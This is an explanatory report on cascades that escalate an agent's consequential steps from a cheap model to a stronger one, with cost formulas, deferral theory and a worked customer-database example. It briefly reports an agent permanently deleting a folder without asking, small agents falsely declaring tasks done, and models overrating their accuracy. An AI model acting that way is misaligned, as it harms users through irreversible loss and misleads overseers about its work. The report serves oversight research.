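# Cascades that hand an agent's consequential steps from a fast model to a stronger one

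## What a model cascade is and why agents need one that works step by step

A model cascade is an arrangement of two or more AI models in which the cheapest runs first and a more capable, more expensive one runs only when something triggers it. This saves money because the cheapest model answers many requests just as well. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, vary widely in what they cost to run. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) compares two Claude 3 models priced at $1.25 and $75 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

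Engineers first built cascades to answer single questions and more recently adapted them for agents, which also take actions. An agent's mistake can delete a file or send money to the wrong account, so its cascade must identify both the steps the fast model will probably get wrong and the steps where an error would do damage. Most existing designs measure how likely an error is. This report examines whether their signals also detect which errors would do damage.

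### The agent's loop and the two tiers

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. An agent works in a loop, and each turn of the loop is a step. In each step, the agent reads the record so far, reasons about what to do next, issues an action (usually a tool call, which is a structured command to another program) and adds the result to the record. *SWE-Router* (2026), which concerns agents that repair software, represents a run as a problem description followed by a thought, an action and an observation for each step.

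In a two-tier cascade, the cheap tier handles each step unless the system escalates it to the strong tier. The tiers may be a small model and a large one, or a single model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and on. The potential savings are considerable. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which agents operating ordinary desktop software needed 20 to 35 steps, hundreds of thousands of tokens and tens of minutes per task. When a large model handled every step, a task could cost more than a dollar.

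This report uses one invented example throughout. A company asks an agent to tidy its customer database by merging duplicates and dropping unused accounts. The run takes 40 steps. Thirty-four are reads of tables, logs and settings, and five are small, reversible edits. The remaining step, step 31, deletes 2,000 customer records from a table that keeps no version history. The hardest step is step 12, where the agent has to work out from a messy import log why the same customers keep appearing twice. At step 22, a query for recent orders returns truncated results, with no warning that rows are missing.

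### Routing and cascading

Routing and cascading are two strategies for dividing work between models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines routing as a single decision that maps a query (one request to a model) to one model from the pool. Cascading runs the smaller model first and moves to a larger one only if the response looks inadequate. This lets a cascade judge an actual answer instead of predicting from the query as a router does, but it adds the cost of the smaller model's answer even when that answer is rejected.

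The distinction between routing and cascading also applies within a single model. Moslem and Kelleher mention AdaptThink, which routes by deciding at the outset whether to turn thinking on, and Continue-Thinking, which cascades by first estimating how good the answer produced without thinking is and then deciding whether to continue.

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, put both strategies into one piece of mathematics. For a query $x$ and a model $i$, let $\hat{q}_i(x)$ be the estimated quality of the model's output and $\hat{c}_i(x)$ its estimated cost. The best router picks the model with the largest

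$$\hat{q}_i(x) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_i(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much quality a unit of cost has to buy. Suppose the cheap model has estimated quality 0.7 at cost 0.1, and the strong one 0.9 at cost 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the scores are 0.69 and 0.80 and the strong model wins; with $\lambda = 0.5$ they are 0.65 and 0.40 and the cheap one does. A cascade solves the same kind of problem again after each answer, with estimates that now take the answer into account. Dekoninck and colleagues also combined the two, letting the system reroute to any model until some answer is good enough, and this beat either strategy alone by up to 14% on SWE-Bench, a set of real software repairs. They identify the accuracy of the quality estimates as the critical factor in all of this. Nothing in the formula prevents $\hat{q}$ from standing for expected damage, incidentally. Designers of routers have mostly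 used accuracy or user preference.

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes an early cascade that used a small scoring model, trained to estimate from a question and an answer whether the answer was reliable. To tell from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving, the cascade sent each headline to GPT-J first and accepted any answer that scored above 0.96. It sent the remaining headlines to a second model, J1-L, accepted answers that scored above 0.37, and sent the rest to GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for every headline and was 1.5% more accurate, partly because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

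*Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) chooses a model without first generating a trial answer. Its router uses the query to estimate the probability that the small model's response would be at least as good as the large one's, or within a set margin of it. Ding, Mallick and colleagues report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality. They define an easy query as one on which the small model matches the large one, even if the query is hard in the ordinary sense, so difficulty depends on which two models are compared. RouteLLM takes much the same approach but learns from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. It calls the strong model when the predicted chance of that model winning reaches a threshold, and Ong and colleagues report that this cuts costs by more than a factor of two.

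FrugalGPT may consult several models on one question, while the other two consult only one, but all three choose which model's answer to use once per query. Their published savings also warrant some caution. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that LLMRouterBench, a larger comparison from 2026, found that several sophisticated routers do not consistently beat simple baselines.

### Why one choice per query fits agents badly

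A router of this kind would probably send all 40 steps of the database request to the cheap tier, including the deletion, because a request like "merge the duplicates and remove the dead accounts" sounds routine. If the router erred the other way, the strong tier would get all 40 steps, and the company would pay top price for 34 lookups. A FrugalGPT-style cascade is worse in one respect, because it scores the outcome only after the cheap tier has finished. That works for questions, where a bad answer can be thrown away without harm, but here the 2,000 records would already be gone.

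It is also hard to tell from the request how difficult the work will be. Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *R2V Agent*, list what can make a familiar task risky halfway through: a tool that fails intermittently, a truncated result, hostile instructions hidden in something the agent reads, or an earlier mistake that later steps build on. Nobody could have predicted step 22 from the wording of the request. *SWE-Router* argues that a decision based on the problem description alone often has a large Bayes error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with only that information. It proposes a router that reads the partial run. *LEASH* (2026) keeps an initial choice for tasks plainly beyond the weak agent and adds a second gate that monitors each action in the remaining tasks.

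Wei and colleagues studied where small models fail. Failed runs by one of them, EvoCUA-8B, were on average 2.8 times as long as its successful ones. Failed runs also contained far more repeated actions, which suggests the agent was stuck in a loop. But in a sizeable fraction of the failures, the model ended by declaring the task done. In those runs, every action still looked plausible after the agent had strayed from the user's goal. So long stretches of a run need no help, but a single step doesn't always reveal when help is needed.

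*AgentRouter* (2026) notes that the quality of a run cannot be divided into separate scores for its steps, because a weaker model at one step can degrade the input to the next. This makes it hard to choose a model for each step and to evaluate that choice.

The alternative is to choose a model before every call. In *TwinRouterBench* (2026), the "query" at each step is everything visible so far, including the user's requests, the agent's earlier messages, tool outputs, logs and half-finished edits, and the router picks a model for the next call only. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), an early version, ran a free model by default and called GPT-4 for a step if the free model kept producing output in the wrong format or chose an action it had already repeated a set number of times in a row. Later systems replaced these rules with trained monitors, with large reported savings. Wei and colleagues claim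 success rates comparable to using the large model throughout, at up to 74.6% lower cost. These are the builders' own figures, from benchmarks where the only consequence of a failed run is a lower score.

In *TRIM* (Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes a mathematical solution one step at a time and a scoring model rates each step. When a step is rated poorly, the system discards it and has a large model rewrite it. On one benchmark, the better versions of this method matched the large model's performance with 80% fewer large-model tokens. The method depends on being able to discard a step after seeing it. An agent's cascade can discard a proposed action, but not one that has already run. The stall detector of Wei and colleagues scores each step after the agent has carried it out, then brings in the large model for the next decision. This can help an agent that keeps clicking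 the wrong button, but it comes too late for step 31, which has already run.

When a step-level cascade escalates, the strong tier can help in one of three ways. It can take over and choose the actions itself, either for a step or, as in *LEASH*, until the task ends. It can advise the cheap tier, which continues to act. Or it can check a finished stretch of work, as Wei and colleagues have it do at milestones, and return control to the cheap tier if the work passes.

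### Difficulty and consequence

A step's difficulty doesn't determine how consequential it is. The cheap tier may well fail to interpret the log at step 12, but then the agent just reads the log again. The deletion at step 31 is consequential, yet it is easy to write because it is one line in a language that every current model writes fluently. Even the BudgetMLAgent rules would leave it with the cheap tier, since the command is well formed and the agent issues it only once.

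Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compare a search and an irreversible transfer that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A trigger based only on the chance of error has to treat them alike. The stakes of a step, meaning the loss if it goes wrong, are separate from that chance, and we can determine much about them without knowing anything about the model. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action's consequence by whether the environment offers a way to restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches beyond the user's own data, and whether the action gives someone lasting access. A deletion from a store with no version history fails the first test regardless of the model's confidence.

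Agents do make this kind of mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of situations in which an agent should hold back, includes an instruction that begins with archiving a single file and ends with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. The jump in scope is a good reason to suspect an error in the instruction, but Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking. It had no technical difficulty with the step, so a monitor that checks for signs of difficulty would have found little.

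How much does it matter which quantity the trigger follows? Zhang and colleagues simulated 20-action runs under both rules, with equal spending on computation. Their system chooses among safeguards, such as a verification step or human approval, and does not call a stronger model, but it faces the same problem of ranking steps. When it ranked actions by estimated failure probability, 48.8% of runs had no failed action at all, and 14.75% contained at least one failure with serious consequences. When it ranked them by estimated consequence, the first figure fell to 43.5% and the second to 4.4%. The second rule also sent twice as many actions to a human, so the comparison isn't quite even. And since the researchers chose the failure rates and assumed how well each safeguard works, the result shows that the two rankings can come apart, without showing how far they do in real deployments. (How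 to combine them in one formula is a matter for the next section.)

Harmless and consequential steps are harder to separate than the example so far suggests. Step 22 only reads data, but if the agent mistakes the truncated table for the full one, customers with recent orders look inactive and end up among the 2,000. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how an agent makes an unverified assumption early on and builds later steps on it, until it is acting on accumulated inference with no verified fact underneath. A read is harmless as long as nothing irreversible depends on it. This is a reason to scrutinise the deletion, where the earlier errors turn into damage, provided that whoever reviews it can see what the deletion is based on.

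Such steps seem to be rare. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool calls sampled from its public interface, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, if such calls fell at random, a little over a quarter of 40-step runs would contain at least one. The estimate is limited because a model did the labelling, it was given single calls without the rest of the run, and the category includes usually trivial actions such as emailing a customer. Still, if the order of magnitude is right, a trigger that never fired would be right about irreversibility on more than 99% of steps, so average accuracy would be almost useless for judging whether a trigger catches the deletions.

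Training can also hide the difference. Hemadri and colleagues label every step in their router's training data as risky if the small model's run failed and safe if it succeeded. This is a reasonable way to learn the probability of failure, but in the database example it would give the same label to a run that misformatted its final report and a run that deleted active customers. If the test of success checked only that the duplicates were gone, the second run would pass, and the router would learn that all 40 steps in that run were safe.

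## Deciding which steps deserve the stronger model

Whether a step deserves the strong tier depends on how much loss the strong tier would prevent and what it costs to call. Suppose the cheap tier has proposed an action that the agent hasn't yet carried out. If the cascade lets the action through, it is wrong with probability $p$ and a wrong action costs $L$, so the expected loss is $pL$. If the cascade escalates, the strong tier gets the step wrong with probability $q$, and the company also pays an extra cost $c$ for the larger model's tokens and the delay. The expected total is then $qL + c$. Escalating is the better choice when $qL + c$ is less than $pL$, which rearranges to

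$$(p - q) \times L > c$$

The left-hand side is the average loss that escalation prevents, and the right-hand side is the price of escalating. The loss prevented is the gap between the two tiers' failure probabilities multiplied by the stakes, so the cheap tier's failure probability matters only relative to the stronger tier's.

### Two steps from the database run

The table works through two steps of the database example with invented numbers.

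| | Reading the import log (step 12) | Deleting 2,000 records (step 31) |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, cheap tier's chance of error | 10% | 1% |
| $q$, strong tier's chance of error | 2% | 0.4% |
| $L$, loss if the step goes wrong | $0.20 | $10,000 |
| $c$, extra cost of escalating | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| $(p-q) \times L$, expected saving | $0.016 | $60 |
| Worth escalating? | No | Yes |
| Escalated by a router that acts when $p$ exceeds 5%? | Yes | No |

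The log step is much harder than the deletion, but escalating it would cost 5 cents and save only 1.6 cents. Escalating the deletion also costs 5 cents but saves $60, even though the cheap tier gets it right 99 times in 100.

A router that escalates whenever $p$ exceeds 5% gets both steps wrong. It wastes 3.4 cents by escalating the log and forgoes $59.95 by not escalating the deletion. No other fixed threshold gets both right, because the log has the higher $p$ and any threshold low enough to escalate the deletion also escalates the log.

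The company could accept that and set the threshold at 0.5%, which would probably send nearly every step to the strong tier. For a run known to contain a $10,000 step, this would be worth the money, since escalating all 40 steps costs $2. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports a similar result for single questions. On hard mathematics problems, one large model used alone usually beat a cascade once a mistake cost more than $0.10. But most runs contain no such step, and a company that can identify the deletion gets most of the protection for 5 cents.

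### A threshold that moves with the stakes

If the strong tier never erred, $q$ would be zero and the rule would be to escalate when $p > c/L$. With $c$ at 5 cents, that threshold on $p$ is 25% for the log and 0.0005% for the deletion, or one error in 200,000. When $q$ is above zero, it adds to the threshold, raising it to 27% for the log and just over 0.4% for the deletion.

So the threshold has to fall as the stakes rise, and anyone who fixes a single threshold for all steps is assuming equal stakes everywhere. It is easy to work out what stakes they are assuming. With $c$ at 5 cents and $q$ at zero, a 5% threshold is correct for a step where an error costs exactly $1, so the 5% router prices a lookup and an unrecoverable deletion at a dollar each. (Hemadri and colleagues derive their threshold in this way, from one fixed penalty for failure.)

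Card fraud raises the same problem. In an example from Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase, because doing so may prevent further fraud, and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because doing so annoys a customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 15%, and a $5,000 purchase once it passes about 2.3%. The bank should therefore refuse a $5,000 purchase even when it is 95% likely to be honest.

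In Elkan's example, some mistakes do more harm than others, which the inequality above doesn't account for. When the strong tier wrongly blocks a legitimate deletion, the company loses an afternoon, not $10,000. If most of the strong tier's errors are of this kind, the rule as written understates the case for escalating, and $q$ should multiply a smaller loss than $p$ does.

### From character readers to cascades

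The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem, with weights for the various types of error, for correct readings and for rejections, where the machine declines to read a character. The result, now called Chow's rule, is usually stated more simply. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), the machine rejects a case when its probability of error exceeds a threshold set by the relative weights of errors and rejections. If a misread cheque costs $2 to put right and a clerk can read one for 10 cents, the machine should reject any cheque it has more than a 5% chance of misreading. This threshold is again $c/L$, assuming the clerk never makes a mistake.

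A single threshold makes sense if every mistake does about the same harm. Later theorists dropped that assumption. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the loss depends on which mistake is made, and the classifier rejects when the expected loss of its best decision exceeds the cost of rejecting. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of rejecting can vary from case to case. Either change allows different thresholds for different cases, so existing theory can already account for stakes.

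Chow's rule has no $q$, because it gives every rejection a fixed penalty whatever happens to the case afterwards. In a cascade another model takes over, and it may be wrong too. Research on learning to defer accounts for this by modelling the errors of whoever receives the case. An early paper is *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trace the reject option to Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between accuracy and rejections. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, they show that when all errors count equally and asking the expert carries no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the classifier's expected error is at least as high as the expert's. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds a penalty for asking. Its penalty for deferring is a fixed $\beta$,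 plus $\alpha$ if the expert is wrong. The expected penalty is therefore $\alpha q + \beta$, which is $qL + c$ with the same $L$ for every case.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues derive the corresponding optimal rule for a two-model cascade, which is to escalate when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first's by more than $c$. That difference equals $p - q$, so their rule is the inequality above with $L = 1$. Their analysis counts errors, but they remark that extending it to unequal costs is straightforward.

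Their main interest is in when a cascade can get by on the cheap model's confidence and ignore $q$. It can if ranking the cases by $p$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p - q$, as happens when the strong model is equally reliable on every case. They identify three situations where this can fail:

- The strong model is a specialist, so the cheap model's doubtful cases may include ones where the strong model is worse.
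- Some answers are so noisy that both models can only guess.
- The inputs have changed since someone fitted the confidence estimates.

Unequal stakes make the condition harder to meet, because ranking by $p$ must then match ranking by the expected saving, $(p - q) \times L$. The log and the deletion fail this condition because the log ranks first by $p$ but the deletion ranks first by expected saving. A more accurate confidence signal would not fix this mismatch.

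Where confidence is not a good enough guide, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small extra model to predict how the two models will compare on a new example, using examples that both have already answered. Its prediction is a usable substitute for $p - q$ and doesn't require a call to the strong model. Such data is harder to collect for agents. Two models can answer the same thousand questions, but once two agents choose different actions, they face different situations and their later steps no longer correspond.

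### Why the probabilities have to be right

A router with a single threshold can work well even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as it ranks the steps correctly. Elkan describes how naive Bayes, a common family of classifiers, gives estimates that are too extreme but tend to be ranked correctly, and suggests using trial and error to find a cut-off that works. This corrects only one threshold, so when the threshold varies from 25% down to 0.0005%, the estimates have to be calibrated over the whole range, so that about one in ten of the steps given a 10% risk fails, and about one in a hundred of those given 1%.

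DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, analyse the case where the strong tier is a human whose answer counts as correct. The best threshold is again the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error. They show that a constant bias in a model's estimate of its own accuracy shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the cheap tier overrates its accuracy by five percentage points, the log's threshold rises from 25% to 30%, which hardly matters, but the deletion's rises from 0.0005% to slightly more than 5%, about ten thousand times too high.

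DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also found that bias of this size is common. Eight models made predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. From those choices, they inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy, which was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

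Telling a model the stakes helped only sometimes. In one test, the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be and said that a wrong action carried four times the penalty of escalating. Qwen3.5-9B then made the better choice 63.9% of the time, barely more than the 62.0% it reached without the penalty information. Adding extended thinking raised this to 78.8%. A version fine-tuned to write out the calculation was almost perfect when the prompt stated the accuracy, but when the prompt left it out, the model made up a figure, usually an optimistic one. Ordinary code could do the multiplication, but it would still need a good estimate of the accuracy, $p$.

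Errors in $p$ also do more damage on steps with higher stakes, so calibration matters most there. Hemadri and colleagues prove that acting on imperfect estimates raises the average loss by at most the failure penalty times the average gap between the estimated and true probabilities. If we replace their fixed penalty with $L$, a gap of one percentage point can cost up to $100 on the deletion and a fifth of a cent on the log.

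But errors are often rare on those steps, and calibration is hardest to establish for rare errors. A few hundred steps are enough for a rough check on an estimate of 10%. If the fast model completes 300 deletions without a mistake, the usual 95% bound still allows an error rate of about 1%. Supporting a figure of 0.0005% would take around 600,000 clean deletions. Even telling a 1% error rate from a 0.4% one, as in the worked example, takes roughly 3,000 checked deletions for each model by the standard sample-size formula. If irreversible actions make up 0.8% of the total, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, a designer would have to collect about 375,000 steps to find 3,000 of them.

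Averaging calibration over all steps hides errors on the rare irreversible ones, much as averaging accuracy does. If a router assigns a 1% risk to every irreversible action when the true risk is 10%, its average error rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point at Anthropic's rate of irreversible actions.

Designers can produce extra failures, for example by replaying runs with broken tools or truncated results. The training data then contain far more failures than real work does, so the estimates are too high. Elkan gives a formula to correct for this. If half the training examples are failures but only 1% of real steps are, an estimate of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 8%. The correction assumes that the extra failures are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as natural ones, which seems doubtful when the failures are staged.

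### Classes of action instead of prices

The worked example also took $L$ as given, but in practice hardly anyone knows it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption of known, fixed costs among their limitations. The cost of an error varies from case to case and needs its own estimate, as Elkan (2001) points out in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, which announces a paper with Zadrozny.

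Zellinger and Thomson make such an estimate for medical diagnosis. They define the price of an error as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid it, and calculate it from malpractice data. Roughly one in 1,500 diagnostic errors leads to a lawsuit, which costs about $500,000, so the price is $333 per error. Their inputs are rough, and elsewhere they put the price between $100 and $1,000. The calculation also counts only what the defendant pays, so it leaves out most of the harm to patients. An agent's designer could make the same mistake by counting only the cost of an engineer's time to rebuild the deleted table and leaving out the harm to customers.

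The decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. Zellinger and Thomson recommend recomputing the best choice over a range of prices, because it tends to stay the same across wide parts of that range. In the database example, escalating the deletion is worthwhile for any loss above $8.33, and escalating the log is worthwhile only if a misreading costs more than about 63 cents. A company that doesn't know whether its 2,000 records are worth $1,000 or $100,000 can therefore escalate the deletion without finding out.

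Designers can therefore sort actions into classes, commonly read-only, reversible and irreversible, and give each class a rough loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that errors in the three classes cost $0.20, $5 and $10,000. With $c$ at 5 cents, the strong tier must then reduce the chance of error by 25 percentage points to be worth calling for a read, by one point for a reversible edit and by 0.0005 points for an irreversible action. The cascade can leave almost all reads to the cheap tier and escalate every irreversible action on which the strong tier is even slightly better. It needs good probability estimates only for the reversible edits. In the database run, that means escalating the deletion and deciding case by case on five of the 40 steps.

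Reversibility is only a stand-in for loss, so a cascade that relies on it can escalate too often or too rarely. An email to a customer is irreversible but usually trivial, so escalating every email wastes money. Failing to escalate a step because it looks reversible is more dangerous. An edit can be undone only if someone notices the error while the old version still exists. If undoing a bad edit costs $5, but one in 50 goes unnoticed until the version history expires and then costs $1,000, the average loss is about $25. The improvement needed to justify escalation then drops from 1 percentage point to 0.2.

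The tool's name isn't enough to classify a step either, because the same database tool can run a lookup or a deletion. Whoever assigns the class has to read the command and know whether the table keeps a history. How reliably a model can do that is an empirical question.

### Errors that surface later

Classes also fail to account for errors that cause losses several steps later. The truncated query at step 22 is a read, with a nominal loss of $0.20. But if misreading it adds 50 percentage points to the chance that step 31 deletes active customers, the real stakes of step 22 are about $5,000, and almost any improvement would justify escalating it. At step 22, though, nobody may know that a deletion is coming, and a designer who treated every read as a possible $5,000 mistake would end up using the strong tier for everything.

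Escalating the deletion itself helps. If the strong tier catches four out of five wrong deletions at step 31, the stakes of step 22 fall from $5,000 to $1,000. Escalating an early step is therefore worth less when a reliable check comes just before the irreversible action, and more of the steps leading up to that action can stay on the cheap tier.

Another approach is to change what $p$ measures. Hemadri and colleagues train their router on the outcomes of whole runs, so its $p$ is the chance that the run fails, which includes the later effects of an early mistake. For the inequality to remain valid, $q$ must become the chance that the run fails if the strong tier handles this step and the cascade then continues as usual. Hemadri and colleagues don't estimate that. Their labels don't show whether a failed run would have succeeded with the large model, and their cost formula leaves out failures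 after an escalation. This in effect sets $q$ to zero, so a run that would fail with either model looks like an excellent candidate for the large one.

### When both tiers lack the same fact

Sometimes the strong tier is no more likely to be right than the fast one. Suppose the request to drop unused accounts doesn't specify whether a customer who orders once a year counts as unused, and only the sales manager knows. Both tiers have to guess, so $p$ equals $q$ and escalation doesn't help, however high the stakes. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe similar noisy cases, where the fast model's low confidence triggers an escalation but the stronger model does no better than chance. A trigger based on stakes alone would waste the call in the same way.

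Mozannar and Sontag note that an expert may have information that the model can't see. For a step like this one, only that information matters. The inequality extends to this case by sending the step to the destination with the smallest total of $L$ times its error probability plus its cost. The figures below are invented.

| Who or what settles the step | Chance of error | Extra cost | Expected total if $L$ = $100 | Expected total if $L$ = $10,000 |
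|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap tier alone | 30% | $0 | $30.00 | $3,000.00 |
| Strong tier | 30% | $0.05 | $30.05 | $3,000.05 |
| A further query covering two years of orders | 2% | $0.01 | $2.01 | $200.01 |
| A question to the sales manager | 0.1% | $10 | $10.10 | $20.00 |

The stronger model ranks last whether $100 or $10,000 is at risk. The extra query is the best choice at $100, and the manager's time is worth paying for at $10,000.

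The cascade has to tell a hard step from one where a fact is missing, but a confidence score may be equally low for both. Knowing what the fast model is unsure about would help. A stronger model may find an answer that is already in the transcript, but if the answer isn't there, the agent has to look elsewhere or ask.

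## Letting the cheap model ask for help

The simplest way to decide when to escalate is to let the cheap model decide, since it already reads every step. It works on the task until it judges that it needs help, then calls the stronger model. This requires no training data and no second model to monitor the first. The drawback is that the model deciding when to escalate is the same one whose mistakes the cascade has to catch.

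### The advisor tool

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a commercial version of this design, the advisor tool, in April. A developer adds the advisor to the agent's tools, and the cheap model, which Anthropic terms the executor, can call it as it would web search or the command line. The executor decides only when to call, because the call itself carries no content. Anthropic's servers forward the transcript to the stronger model, which returns guidance, and the executor continues the task.

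The launch results come from the vendor, Anthropic, and involve three Claude models, which from smallest to largest are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus 4.6 advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent web searching, an Opus advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. Haiku with the advisor still scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, but it cost 85% less. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet with an advisor scored higher and cost less than Sonnet alone on BrowseComp and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

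The software comparison changed more than one thing. Sonnet alone ran with thinking on, while Sonnet with the advisor ran with thinking off and a prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Some of the saving may therefore come from turning off thinking, and some of the gain from the prompt. A run with the advisor could still be cheaper, since good advice can spare the executor a long detour and is typically only 400 to 700 tokens of text. In a later result from Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor (Fable is a class above Opus) scored within 10% of Fable 5 alone on another software benchmark, at 63% of the price.

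These are all scores for finished tasks. A high score is compatible with an executor that asks about awkward algorithms and never about deletions.

### When the executor calls

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, as of December 2026, warns that executors tend to call the tool too rarely, particularly on coding tasks. This happens even though the tool's built-in description encourages a call near the start of a complex task and another when the work gets difficult.

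If the executor had not called the advisor in its first step, Anthropic tried adding a reminder before the second. The reminder pointed this out and suggested calling now if the task involved a non-obvious design decision or a failure mode that the executor had not ruled out. It raised pass rates by about 7 percentage points with Haiku 4.5 as the executor, had no measurable effect with Sonnet, and lowered pass rates slightly with Opus.

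Sonnet called the advisor immediately in 74% of the attempts that included the reminder, and Haiku did so in 98%. The reminder's wording was conditional, but Haiku seems to have treated it as an unconditional instruction. Sonnet called the advisor more often with the reminder but did no better, so a high rate of calls doesn't show that the calls are useful.

One reason an early reminder to call the advisor may hurt is that the advisor knows only what the executor has found so far. At the second step that may be almost nothing, and Anthropic notes that such a call can take the place of a better one later. On workloads where the first call normally came at the seventh step or later, the reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. On a browsing workload where the executor already called in 86% of cases, calls increased and scores did not drop. The tests are internal and Anthropic describes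 the drop as a correlation, so the safest course is the one it recommends, which is to measure when the executor tends to call and then set the reminder later than that.

In the database run, a reminder at step 2 would bring in the strong tier when the transcript held little more than a list of tables. The advisor might recommend taking a backup before deleting anything, which would be very valuable advice. But it could not warn about the truncated query, because that comes at step 22.

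For coding, Anthropic also supplies a longer prompt that aims for two or three calls per task. The executor should call the stronger model before it starts substantive work, when it gets stuck, when it considers changing its approach, and when it believes the task is complete. It can find files and read sources before the first call, because Anthropic counts these as orientation. Only the calls about being stuck require the executor to recognise its own difficulties, which is harder than telling whether it is at the start or end of the task.

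The final call to the advisor suits software work better than the database run. Anthropic tells the executor to save its work before this call, in case the session ends while the advisor is still running. That is sensible for a code file, because the executor can revise it once the advice arrives. In the database run, the task looks finished to the agent only after step 31, so the advisor would be reviewing a deletion that nobody can reverse.

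### Reporting progress at every step

A cascade can also check for progress after every step, rather than waiting for the cheap model to request help. *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large model and a small one. The large model frames the task and plans the work in the first few steps, and then the small model takes over. After each step, the small model writes a sentence or two on whether the latest actions have brought the goal closer, followed by TRUE or FALSE. If it writes FALSE, the large model takes control until it reports progress itself or reaches its step limit.

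The allowance grows when the run keeps stalling. In the experiments it was

$$\min(B_{\max},\; 2 + 2l)$$

steps, where $l$ is the number of negative reports in a row and $B_{\max}$ is a cap. One negative report therefore brings up to four steps of help, and a second in a row brings up to six, if the cap allows. Compared with a fixed allowance, this raised accuracy on a web-research benchmark from 32.5% to 33.9%. That is a difference of four questions out of 289, so it says little about whether the growing allowance is better.

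The overall results are stronger. On the same 289 web questions, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 18.3% alone, a model with 38 billion scored 34.6%, and the two together scored 33.9% while finishing 1.36 times as fast as the large model. On difficult mathematics, the scores were 8.0%, 23.3% and 21.1%, and the pair was 2.31 times as fast as the large model. Switching between the models at random scored only 22.3% on the web questions and 9.2% on the mathematics, so the timing of the switches mattered. In a second agent system, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the pair scored 22.5% on the web questions, against 14.2% for the small model and 25.5% for the large one. Gao and colleagues measured time but not monetary cost in these comparisons.

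The small model was fairly good at detecting when it was making no progress. Its progress reports were wrong in about 3% of cases in the first system and 7% in the second, where the models followed instructions less well. When it wrongly reported progress, it corrected the error at the next step at least 95% of the time. Asking for a report only every fifth step lowered accuracy by 2.1 points in the first system and 3.1 in the second, and saved little time.

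The small model also requested help often. Even with the growing allowance, control switched from one model to the other between about 45% of pairs of consecutive steps. Each run of steps by the large model involves at most two switches, so the large model must have taken at least a fifth of the steps.

Gao and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion one instead of the 7-billion one. On the web questions, the pair scored 12.8%, compared with 9.7% for the small model alone and 25.5% for the large one. It therefore made up only about a fifth of the difference, while the pair with the 7-billion model made up nearly three quarters. Gao and colleagues conclude that collaboration works better when the gap between the models is larger, but the pair with the largest gap did badly here. Perhaps the smallest model could not tell when it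 was stuck, though they give no error rate for its reports of being stuck.

Even accurate reports cover only progress. If the database agent wrongly deletes active customers at step 31, it will probably report that it has come closer to a tidy database, and by its own understanding of the task it will be right. The agent also reports only after it has used its tools, so AgentCollab, like the stall detector of Wei and colleagues, acts too late to prevent a deletion.

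### How readily different models escalate

Two cheap models with the same instructions can differ greatly in how often they escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in eight models. The models escalated to a human rather than to a stronger model, and the tasks were binary predictions about recorded decisions, such as whether raters called a comment toxic or which of two films a viewer preferred. None of the tasks involved a tool call, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

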